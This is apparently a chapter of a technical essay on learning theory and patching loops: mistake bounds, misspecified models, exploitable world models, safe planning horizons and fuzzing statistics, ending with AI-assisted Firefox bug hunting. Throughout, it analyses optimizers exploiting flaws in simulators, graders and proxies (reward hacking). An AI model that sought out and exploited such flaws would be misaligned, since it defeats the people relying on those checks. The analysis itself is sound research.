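Suppose a simulator has to predict whether a gripper will hold or drop a load, and the heaviest load the gripper can hold is 1, 2, 3 or 4 kg. A mistake tree lays out a series of tests in which each answer determines the next test. This table lists every path through a small mistake tree.

| First test | Result | Second test | Result | Heaviest load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | Holds | 4 kg | Holds | 4 kg |
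| 3 kg | Holds | 4 kg | Drops | 3 kg |
| 3 kg | Drops | 2 kg | Holds | 2 kg |
| 3 kg | Drops | 2 kg | Drops | 1 kg |

A hostile teacher asks about 3 kg and, whatever the learner predicts, says the opposite is true. The teacher then does the same with the second test. Every pair of answers fits one of the four limits, so the teacher has been consistent, and the learner has made two mistakes.

The Littlestone dimension of a set of hypotheses is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree, in which all paths are equally long and each fits at least one hypothesis. No learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than this depth, because the teacher can follow the tree and contradict every prediction. Littlestone proves that one learner never makes more mistakes than this. It sides with the group of hypotheses that has the deeper tree, rather than the larger group as in the halving algorithm. The two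 groups can't both have trees as deep as the current one, because joining those trees under the present test would make a deeper tree. So every mistake leaves the learner with a shallower tree than before.

For the gripper, the dimension is 2, the same as the halving limit of log₂ 4. The dimension can be much lower than the halving limit. If a simulator is wrong in exactly one of a million situations, the halving limit is log₂ of a million, or about 20, but the dimension is 1. The learner predicts that every situation is fine, and its first mistake identifies the exception.

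### A million cells

If a simulator divides all possible situations into a million cells and is either right or wrong in each, the number of corrections it may need depends on what the person patching it knows about the pattern of errors.

| What is known about the wrong cells | Corrections needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| There is exactly one | 1 |
| They follow one of 1,024 known rules | At most 10 |
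| They are all the cells up to some point | 19 |
| They form at most one unbroken run | 38 |
| They form at most 10 runs | 320 |
| They form at most 1,000 runs | 18,905 |
| They could be any subset | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, correcting one cell gives no information about the others, so each patch covers a single cell, and a hostile teacher can find fault with all million in turn. There are 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, so halving also gives a limit of one million corrections. With 1,024 rules, each correction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so ten corrections are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

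*How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) proves exact formulas for cells arranged in a line, and the figures for runs follow from them. The formulas also show that making a simulator more detailed by splitting every cell in two adds two corrections if the errors form one run and 20 if they form ten, because each end of each run takes one more correction to locate. If the errors could be any subset of the cells, the split adds a million corrections.

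Ten corrections are enough only if the learner can propose the majority vote of the remaining rules, which may not match any single rule. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking. One majority of the remaining rankings may put A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A, so their vote isn't a ranking. A vote among physical models could likewise produce a simulator that obeys no consistent physics. Angluin notes that keeping a list of every remaining rule is also impractical for most problems.

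KataGo learned to stop the ring attack almost one version at a time, so it behaved like a learner in one of the lower rows.

### A simple rule with no limit on mistakes

The gripper's limit could also be any weight between 0 and 4 kg, including fractions. The teacher asks about 2 kg and contradicts the learner's answer. Depending on the correct answer, the teacher next asks about 1 or 3 kg, then keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range and contradicting the learner. There are always possible limits on both sides of the middle, so the teacher never has to stop, and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

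By another common measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, this is about as simple as a learning problem gets. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination, and it largely determines how many random examples a learner needs. For the gripper it is 1, because no weight limit allows the gripper to hold 3 kg but drop 2 kg. The learner would also make mistakes on random loads less often as the range narrowed.

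A learner that always predicts from the middle of the range at least halves it with each mistake. After 12 mistakes, the range is less than a gram wide. The simulator is then wrong about fewer loads, but each error is as bad as the first, because the gripper still drops something the simulator predicted it would hold. An optimizer rewarded for lifting as much as possible would choose loads in this range. An engineer can prevent these drops by setting the simulator's limit at the bottom of the range, which gives up less than a gram of load.

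### Wide and narrow patches

Malomgré and Simoens (2026) compared patches of different widths on a learned safety score in *The Alignment Flywheel*. The score covers a cube, sampled at 8,000 grid points, and should be high only near an expert's path. The learned score was also high at many points far from the path. Each patch lowers the score around one faulty point, and its effect weakens with distance from that point.

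In one version, all patches had the same narrow width. In the other, a program made patches wider the further they were from the path, narrowed any that would have damaged good scores, and skipped faulty points that another patch should already cover.

| | Adaptive width | Fixed width |
|---|---|---|
| Patches allowed per round | 60 | 60 |
| Rounds until no faulty points remained | 16 | Not reached after 25 |
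| Patches used | 834 | 1,500 |
| Good points preserved | 783 of 783 | 783 of 783 |

The faulty scores were all above 0.86. A fixed-width patch lowers the score by 1 at its centre but by only about 0.1 at the next grid point, so on its own it repairs a single point. The widest adaptive patch still lowers the score by more than half at a distance of three grid points, and a few overlapping patches can repair a whole region.

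The two versions ran on slightly different data, so the size of the gap is approximate. Malomgré and Simoens also counted faults only at sampled points, so an optimizer might find others between those points.

Even the adaptive patches numbered in the hundreds, because each covered a group of nearby errors and none was based on what the errors had in common. In the test, a high score was a fault if it occurred more than 0.34 units from the expert's path. A patch that applied this rule directly would have removed every fault in one round, but in a real loop nobody has such a rule at the start.

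### When the teacher is an optimizer

Angluin's teacher always finds an error if there is one, whereas an optimizer looks only for situations that the simulator overrates.

Suppose a reward lies in one of 1,000 rooms, and each world model the learner can propose places it in a particular room. When the model is wrong, the planner goes to that room and finds it empty. This eliminates only one room, so the loop can take 999 rounds. A teacher who chose counterexamples at random would do much better. A wrong model differs from the truth in only two rooms, the one it indicates and the one with the reward, so half the time a random counterexample would reveal the reward.

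Braverman and colleagues generalise this to teachers they call symmetric, who would choose the same counterexample if the model and the truth were swapped. With a symmetric teacher and any finite set of hypotheses, the average number of rounds a learner needs is at most proportional to the set's Littlestone dimension, even if the learner may propose only hypotheses from the set. A planner isn't a symmetric teacher, because it searches for high scores in the model and not in the world.

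The learner might also propose a model with no reward in any room. With Angluin's teacher this is the best possible proposal, because the only counterexample the teacher can give is the room with the reward. A planner, however, finds nothing to exploit in such a model, so the loop ends after one round with a model that is wrong and useless.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies loops in which a learner proposes a program and a checker looks for an input where it fails. The learner can make two kinds of query. For a correctness query, the checker must either confirm that the program is right or return a counterexample. For a counterexample query, it only has to report an error if it has found one, so it may return nothing even if the program is faulty. A search that finds no errors answers only the second kind of query, because the program may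 still be faulty.

If the list of candidate programs is finite and every round rules out at least one, the loop must end. If the list is infinite, the loop may never end, and Jha and Seshia instead ask whether the learner eventually settles on a correct program. A learner can settle on one without ever being able to determine that it has.

Jha and Seshia also prove that a learner can learn strictly less from a checker that finds only counterexamples below a fixed size than from an unrestricted one. Suppose a motor either runs indefinitely or overheats after some number of minutes, and the checker tests runs of up to an hour. If the motor overheats after 90 minutes, the checker will never refute a model that says the motor runs indefinitely. The learner could instead assume that the motor fails just after the longest successful run so far, but if the motor does run indefinitely, the learner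 will keep raising its estimate forever. More rounds don't help, because the checker can't test runs long enough to provide the missing evidence. They mention a similar restriction in industry, where engineers often simulate a system only for about as long as runs they know to be good.

### Random tests in place of a teacher

Angluin offers a practical substitute for a perfect teacher, who could say whether a model is exactly right. The learner tests the model on random cases, uses any error as the next counterexample, and accepts the model if it finds no errors.

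If a model is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, the chance that q independent random tests all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^q. For ε = 1 per cent, 459 tests bring this chance below 1 per cent. Each extra round is another chance to accept a bad model by luck, so Angluin increases the number of tests each time. To keep the total risk over all rounds below 1 per cent, the learner needs 530 tests in the first round and about 69 more in each round than in the one before, which makes 1,154 in the tenth.

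A model that passes these tests is probably wrong in less than 1 per cent of cases, provided that future cases come from the same source as the tests. An optimizer's failure to find an exploit gives no such bound, because the optimizer may have unknown blind spots. But the bound from random tests doesn't apply once an optimizer uses the model, because the optimizer chooses its own cases. The simulated walker with one faulty sequence among 1,048,576 would pass 459 random tests more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and accepting it would be correct by Angluin's standard. An optimizer strong enough to find that sequence would then use it every time.

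## When the true world is outside the set of possible models

Angluin's and Littlestone's bounds assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true, which learning theorists call the realizable case. If none of them is, the problem is misspecified and the bounds no longer hold.

For example, if one of 1,024 rules is true, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes before only that rule is left. If none is true, an eleventh mistake can eliminate the last rule. The learner then has to go back to rules it has already refuted, and there is no limit on how many more mistakes it can make.

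A missing variable has the same effect on a patching loop. Suppose a simulator uses only a load's weight to predict whether a gripper will hold it. The real gripper holds up to 3 kg when its fingers are dry and up to 2 kg when they are damp. On a damp day it drops a 2.5 kg load, so an engineer lowers the simulator's limit to 2.4 kg. On a dry day it holds 2.5 kg, so the engineer raises the limit again. Each patch corrects a real error, but no single limit is right for both dry and damp fingers, so the loop can go on forever. Adding dampness to the simulator would end the loop if nothing else, such as wear or the load's shape, affected the grip.

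The loops in earlier sections differ in whether any series of patches could make the simulator, grader or player exactly right.

| Loop | What "exactly right" would mean | Could patches achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking of a finite circuit | One group for each state of the circuit | Yes |
| Ofria's digital organisms | Measuring replication where the organisms compete | Yes, and the last patch did |
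| Text games modelled as Python programs | The same responses as the real game | For many games, yes |
| KataGo | The correct verdict on every Go position | Almost certainly not |
| The G1 robot's video model | The correct chances of every future image | Almost certainly not |
| Grader for secure file deletion | Telling an overwritten file from a deleted one | No, the container hides the disk |

The table omits the 1982 war game because there were no real space battles for its rules to match. Repair can fail even when the true model is among the possible ones, since none of the Python programs' 21 repair runs removed every error.

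### A model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time

An inexact model may still be very accurate. Suppose a world model correctly predicts the results of 99 per cent of plans and greatly overrates the other 1 per cent. Someone who uses it on randomly chosen plans will get a wrong answer about one time in a hundred, which may be acceptable.

Now suppose a planner uses the same model to score 100 random plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score. If every overrated plan scores higher than every accurately rated one, the planner has a 63 per cent chance of picking an overrated plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent. Errors that make plans look worse than they are do less harm, because they only cause the planner to miss some good plans.

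Patches can reduce the 1 per cent to zero if the problem is realizable, but if it is misspecified, some error always remains and the planner may keep choosing plans that lead to it. For example, if the gripper is rewarded more for heavier loads, an optimizer will choose loads between 2 and 3 kg, where dampness matters, even if such loads were rare in the data.

### Doing as well as the best available model

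A learner without a true hypothesis can still try to match the best one it has. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, measure its success by regret. This is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number that the best single hypothesis would have made on the same cases. They prove that if there are N hypotheses and the best makes at most M mistakes, a learner that randomizes its predictions can keep its expected number of mistakes to at most

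M + √(2M ln N) + ln N.

The following table applies this formula to 1,024 rules, the best of which is wrong in 1 per cent of cases.

| Cases | Best rule's mistakes | Learner's expected mistakes, at most | Regret per case, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 144 | 0.44% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,379 | 0.038% |

The learner ends up almost as accurate as the best rule, but its total number of mistakes keeps growing because the best rule's total does. So the no-regret guarantee Ross and Bagnell prove for their loop doesn't imply that the exploits ever end.

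Later work tightened these bounds. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best achievable regret is proportional to √(Md) + d, where M is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes and d is the Littlestone dimension. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) covers predictions with any number of possible answers, even infinitely many, as when a simulator predicts where an object will land. It shows that the best achievable regret over T cases is proportional to √(dT), once T is at least d. Neither result removes the best hypothesis's own M mistakes from the bound on total mistakes.

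Random errors in the test results are much less of a problem than misspecification because they cancel out over many tests, unlike an error that all the hypotheses share. Suppose one of the 1,024 rules is exactly true, but each test has a 25 per cent chance of giving the wrong result. Another theorem by Ben-David and colleagues shows that the learner then misjudges at most 52 cases on average, however long it runs.

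The regret bound is weaker against an optimizer because it depends on two conditions. The first is that the correct answer must not depend on the learner's actual prediction. Thomas Cover pointed out in 1965 that without this condition the bound fails even with only two hypotheses. Suppose they are "the gripper always holds" and "the gripper always drops". If an adversary sees each prediction and makes the opposite happen, the learner is wrong every time. One of the two hypotheses is still right at least half the time, so the learner's regret is at least half the number of cases.

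An optimizer can't change how the world responds, but it can read a finished simulator and choose a case the simulator gets wrong. Randomized predictions protect the learner only if nobody knows the random draw in advance. Filmus and colleagues show that when M is large compared with d, the best possible guarantee for a learner that doesn't randomize is about 2M mistakes instead of M.

The second condition concerns M, which counts mistakes on the cases that come up. If an optimizer selects those cases, M may be close to the total number of cases, and a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best model is then of little use. The bound also counts all mistakes equally, so a gripper dropping an engine counts the same as one dropping a sponge.

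### Two policies in the wrong order

A planner doesn't need correct scores as long as the best policy in the model is also the best in the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, so that policy A scores higher than policy B in the model but lower in the world.

By this definition, a wrong model can be safe. In one of the paper's examples, a model mixes the true dynamics with 30 per cent pure chance, yet it still ranks every policy in a simple family correctly. The main theorem shows that such luck doesn't extend to large sets of policies. It has four conditions:

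1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the policy can see which state it is in.
2. Both the world and the model give different scores to at least some policies. Otherwise there is nothing to rank.
3. The world and the model don't put all the policies in exactly the same order.
4. The set of policies contains an open subset. This means that it includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the probabilities of its actions, in any of the states.

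Under these conditions, the model always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. A model could also fail to match the world's order in a milder way, by giving equal scores to policies that differ, but the theorem shows that such a model must also reverse some other pair.

The proof treats each policy as a location in a landscape and the policy's score as the height there. Suppose the model's landscape rises most steeply due north, and the world's rises most steeply 5 degrees east of north. Someone who walks 2.5 degrees north of due west climbs slowly in the model and descends slowly in the world. A short enough walk in that direction starts and ends at policies that the model and the world rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, the two landscapes must be steepest in the same direction everywhere. The score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions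 agree throughout one small region, they agree everywhere, and the model and the world rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem does not give the size of the reversal. A model may reverse only pairs of policies whose scores differ by a billionth and still identify the best policy. Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't prevent reversals, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best.

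A short list of policies may avoid exploits, since it contains no open subset. In the paper's example task, one policy earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one earns it in only one of two states. Every possible model of the dynamics ranks these three correctly. It is not known whether a simple test could identify all such safe lists.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

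The paper also gives a version with a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than ε in the world but worse by more than ε in the model. To bound these larger reversals, let δ be the model's worst one-step error, meaning the largest error in the probability it assigns to any event at the next step, over all states and actions.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest total score a policy can earn. The model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if this horizon is at most

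H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so the error has to become a hundred times smaller for the planner to look about ten times further ahead.

An example with two buttons shows that no better formula is possible without further assumptions. A machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. In the world, button A is safe and button B has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine each time. The model swaps the two. With a horizon of 11, always pressing A earns 11 in the world and always pressing B earns 11/1.1, or 10. In the model these scores are reversed, so the model's score for each button is off by exactly 1. With a horizon of 101, always pressing B earns 50.5 in the world out of a possible 101. A planner that trusts the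 model would press B and lose half the possible reward because of a 1 per cent error.

A fixed tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because it is a smaller share of the total. In the last column of this table, the tolerance is instead a tenth of the highest possible score, with the same bound on the loss.

| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of a tenth of the total |
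|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With a proportional tolerance, a hundredfold gain in accuracy extends the horizon almost a hundredfold, which makes long plans look more achievable.

The first row is less encouraging. Since δ is the worst error anywhere, a model that is perfect in 99 per cent of situations and completely wrong in the rest has a δ of 1. Its safe horizon is two steps, despite its high average accuracy. Developers of learned simulators usually report average errors, which are a poor guide to δ. A loop that patches only the exploits it finds can't establish δ either, because δ also covers situations that nobody has visited.

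### Whether richer models make the error negligible

One response is to make the set of models rich enough that one of them is nearly right. In theory, the richest set a computer could use is the set of all programs. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a predictor that mixes all programs and gives shorter ones more initial weight. If some program 1,000 bits long predicts the world well, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, over any amount of data. This holds even if the world itself isn't a program.

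Experiments also provide some support for rich models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reconstructed a world model from the choices of trained agents. The reconstruction became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer-term goals, so competence and an accurate model seem to develop together. But the experiments measured the average error over all transitions, and an optimizer can seek out the transitions with the largest errors.

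Good prediction overall also doesn't guarantee good decisions. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a learner with no true hypothesis may swing between false ones for ever, and may badly misjudge hidden causes. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the learner is 98 per cent sure of the first hypothesis. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps shifting between heads and tails, so tails will eventually be ten ahead and the learner will be equally sure of the second.

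When the error is in the score, the required richness may be unattainable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses agents that maximize a proxy for the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. The same proxy can be useful to an agent with limited capabilities.

The best defense of rich models is that they don't need to be exact. The safe-horizon formula sets a finite target for accuracy, and a model of a robot's task can leave out most of the world. If developers could keep δ below 0.0001 for every situation the robot might get into, the remaining exploits would be small for plans of up to about a hundred steps. However, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that such guarantees usually need an approximation to be good across all states,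 whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

### A world bigger than any model

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who study reinforcement learning, expect the gap to remain. Their big world hypothesis holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), which suggests that economies are such environments, quotes their view that the agent can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor represent the best action for every state. Even infinite data would not change this, according to a 2023 summary of a talk by Javed, published by the Canadian AI institute Amii.

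*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the gap from the fact that an agent is part of its world. Its example is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in this world is a pattern on a finite patch of the grid, so there is always more outside the patch than the agent can store. Predicting further ahead also requires more information. The colour of one cell after 100 steps can depend on any of 201 × 201, or 40,401, cells.

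Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent of any size does worse if it stops learning. This conclusion depends partly on the goal they set, which rewards an agent for continuing to adapt. An agent with a narrower goal might safely stop learning.

Sometimes no model can be right because the model affects the world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at each version and build the road to prove it wrong, so adding detail to the map doesn't help. The attackers trained against each new version of KataGo played much the same role as the builders, although the rules of Go stayed fixed.

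The strongest objection to the big world view is that size alone doesn't make a model wrong. Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the world's starting conditions but be unable to work out most of the consequences. The problem would then be realizable in a sense, but shortcuts in the calculation could still create exploits. Sims's twitching swimmers exploited such a shortcut. Many practical problems are also small. For example, a circuit with 500 latches is a closed world that engineers can describe completely.

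Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that robots and economies are not closed in this way, and they don't recommend waiting for a complete model. According to Amii's summary, Javed favours algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning. For a simulator, this would make patching a permanent part of upkeep, and regret would be the natural measure of success.

### Models that describe only part of the world

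Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, weakens what it means for a model to be true. Instead of one probability for each outcome, as in an ordinary model, an infra-Bayesian model gives a set of possible probabilities and leaves open which applies. The model is true if the actual probabilities always stay within the set. The planner judges each action by its worst case in the set.

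For the gripper, such a model could be that loads up to 2 kg hold, loads above 3 kg drop, and anything may happen in between. This model is true on both dry and damp days, although it doesn't include dampness. Suppose the reward is the weight lifted. In the worst case a 2 kg load earns 2 and a 3 kg load earns nothing, so the planner chooses 2 kg and never drops it. The planner can't exploit a true model of this kind, because an action's worst-case score is never higher than what it earns on average in the world. In this respect the model resembles the abstract models in model checking, which include everything the real system can do.

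Caution can lower the average reward. If a tenth of days are damp, always lifting 3 kg earns 2.7 on average, which is 0.7 more than the cautious planner earns. Appel and Kosoy's learner can recover much of this kind of loss because it considers many partial models at once, and several may be true. Its average reward approaches or exceeds the best worst-case score that any true model offers. If every day has a 10 per cent chance of being damp, a model in which 3 kg loads hold at least 90 per cent of the time is also true, and its worst-case score is 2.7.

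Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but they may not capture how the people around it behave, and those people may react to what the robot did earlier. A partial model can be precise about the objects and leave the people's behaviour open. For problems with a finite number of states, they prove a bound on the average shortfall that halves when the number of rounds of learning quadruples. Their algorithm is too slow for practical use, and it is not known whether a fast one can achieve a similar bound.

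Partial models can also take many more corrections to learn. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner predicts a set of possible answers. It makes a mistake if the set leaves out the actual answer or includes one that the true model rules out. Suppose one of 1,024 lamps is always on and the others may be on or off at any time. Predicting "on or off" for the lamp that is always on is a mistake, but the learner can't detect it because it only ever sees that lamp on. To find the right lamp, it has to risk predicting "on" for one lamp after another. In the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes, compared with at most ten when learning which of 1,024 ordinary rules is true.

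Kosoy's bounds still assume that one of the partial models is true, which is a weaker form of the old assumption. Critics can point out that someone has to choose the sets, and that if a set leaves out a real possibility, such as oil on the gripper's fingers, the model is false and exploitable again. A model in which anything may happen is always true, but a planner can't use it to choose between actions. The best reply is that a useful partial truth is far easier to find than a complete one. An engineer who doesn't know why the gripper sometimes drops 2.5 kg can still establish that it holds 2 kg, at least under the conditions tested.

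## How search strength changes the supply of exploits

When no available model is exactly true, some errors always remain, and the number that become exploits depends on how hard the optimizer searches. Patching may continue because the patches add new flaws, or because a stronger search reaches flaws that were always there. Two simple models with made-up numbers separate these causes.

### Patches that create flaws

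Suppose a simulator starts with N flaws, the search eventually finds every one, and each patch creates m new flaws on average. Patching the first N flaws creates mN more, patching those creates m²N, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total number of patches is N/(1 − m).

| New flaws per patch (m) | Expected patches, starting from 100 flaws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
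| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | No finite number |

At m = 1, each patch replaces one flaw with another on average. If the number of new flaws per patch varies by chance, the flaws eventually die out, but the expected number of patches is infinite. Above 1, the flaws tend to multiply. When m is just below 1, patching a little more carefully saves a lot of work, since lowering m from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total to 500. Lenat's remark that the 1982 tournament rules created more loopholes than they removed would put m above 1, though one round of patches is too few to estimate an average.

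In this model, a stronger search only makes the loop finish sooner. In practice, N and m count only the flaws the optimizer can find, so a stronger optimizer raises N and may also raise m.

### Ten times the search

In the second model, patches are perfect, and each tenfold increase in search uncovers five more exploits. An engineer who tries 1,000 behaviours per round patches each exploit found until no more appear. Raising the budget to 10,000 tries per round uncovers five more, and once those are patched, the search again finds nothing. The same happens at 100,000 and at a million. An engineer who stayed at 1,000 would think the patching had ended.

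This pattern arises when some flaws are far harder to hit than others. Suppose a random try has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting each of five flaws, a 1 in 100 chance of hitting each of another five, and so on down to 1 in 10 billion. A search of N tries mostly finds the flaws with a chance better than 1 in N. There are 50 flaws in total, but the last five take around 10 billion tries each.

Software security offers the best measurements of this effect. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new bugs. Finding the same bugs again was much easier,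 and 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

The estimated effect of extra machines comes from compressing the timings of recorded runs. This assumes that machines share work perfectly, so real runs would need more machine time.

Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds nothing new in a month with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs with 2.5 million. After the company fixes these, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines, double the company's number, finds one at 15 per cent or less. That looks low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about three-quarters of a bug per doubling.

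The law did not fit every program. For some, even exponentially more machines didn't keep the rate of discovery steady. In libxml2, which reads XML files, the fuzzer's progress into untested code sped up again during a three-month run, so a forecast from the first days would have been too low.

Engineers also plot discoveries against time in reliability-growth curves. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the discovery rate as a power law, C/t^α, where t is the time spent searching and α sets how quickly the rate falls. α was between 2 and 4 in experiments with simple fuzzers, and about 0.4 for all the participants in a bug bounty programme combined.

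| α | Discovery rate after ten times as long | Total if the law held for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% of the earlier rate | Finite |
| 2 | 1% | Finite |
| 1 | 10% | Unlimited, with the same number for each tenfold increase |
| 0.4 | 40% | Unlimited, growing fourfold for each tenfold increase |

The second model and Böhme and Falk's law both correspond to α = 1. Results from a simple fuzzer alone suggest that the supply of bugs is finite and nearly used up within months, while the crowd's results suggest that it hardly shrinks. This is probably because the crowd's members search in different ways and new people keep joining. No program has infinitely many bugs, so even the crowd's rate must eventually fall faster, but this may take many years.

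### Counting what has turned up once

A loop's own records can be used to estimate what it has yet to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a search for species. An ecologist who has caught 1,000 insects may want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the number of insects caught. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's.

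Suppose an engineer runs an optimizer 1,000 times from different random starting points, patches nothing in between, and sorts the results.

| Result | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Honest behaviour | 900 |
| Exploit A | 50 |
| Exploit B | 30 |
| Exploit C | 12 |
| Exploit D | 3 |
| Exploits E, F, G, H and I | 1 each |

Five exploits, E to I, appeared only once each in the 1,000 runs, so the chance that the next run produces a new one is about 5/1,000, or one in 200. Only those five runs had a result that appeared in none of the other 999, so the next run should produce a new result about as often.

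The estimate gives the chance of finding a new exploit in the next run, not the number of exploits left. A chance of one in 200 could come from a single exploit that appears in one run in 200 on average, or from half a million exploits that each appear once in 100 million runs. The estimate also requires runs that are independent and alike, and successive attempts by one learning agent are neither. Each patch changes the simulator, so the count has to start again.

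The Good–Turing estimate no longer holds when the searcher changes. Suppose a simulator has 50 more flaws, and the first optimizer hits each of them once in 100 million runs. After a million runs, it has probably found none or one of them, and its Good–Turing estimate is close to zero. This is correct, because its chance of hitting one on the next run is one in two million. A second optimizer with a different method hits each flaw once in 100 runs, so it will almost certainly find all 50 within 1,000 runs. The engineer could not have predicted this from the first optimizer's records, because the chances depend on the searcher as much as on the simulator. Access to the grader's code similarly raised the chances of finding flaws for the attackers on AI benchmarks.

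This has happened in fuzzing. *FishFuzz* (2022) tested a new fuzzer on 28 programs, many of which earlier research had tested heavily. The fuzzer found 25 new bugs in week-long runs. It found one of them in less than a day, in a program that earlier fuzzers had tested for the equivalent of eight weeks.

### Firefox before and after AI search

The Firefox web browser was already among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world when a much stronger searcher became available. Its developer, Mozilla, had run fuzzers on it for years, employed people to attack it, and paid outsiders to report bugs. Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox a month.

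That steady rate gave no sign that the bugs were running out. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, people in the industry had long quietly accepted that they would never eliminate every exploit, and aimed to make exploits too expensive for most attackers. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discussed the possibility that software vulnerabilities are dense in the mathematical sense, like fractions, where there is always another between any two.

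Early in 2026 Mozilla began using Anthropic's language models to search for vulnerabilities. These models can read source code, identify a possible bug and write a test for it. Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities found with Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity.

| Period | Security bugs fixed in Firefox per month |
|---|---|
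| 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

These figures come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20. Fuzzers had missed a third, in the code for laying out tables, for years. Only about 37 of April's 423 fixes came from Mozilla's other techniques, such as fuzzing, so an estimate based on those techniques would have missed most of the bugs available to find.

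Finding so many bugs made Mozilla more optimistic. In April it wrote that "the defects are finite" and that developers will now be able to find them all. It argued that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the model found. If so, stronger models would find the remaining bugs sooner but would not uncover a new kind. Mozilla also warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs might multiply as fast as models find them. In May, it wrote that it had not yet found all the bugs.

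Browser patching still hadn't ended by the autumn. *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes one set of September updates to the two browsers. In November, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reported that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. Mozilla had also begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory bug it found itself, instead of grouping them, so advisory counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

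In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published that same month, OpenAI announced another searcher, a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mozilla rated them high severity. So a new model still found dozens of serious flaws after at least seven months of patching with the help of leading models.

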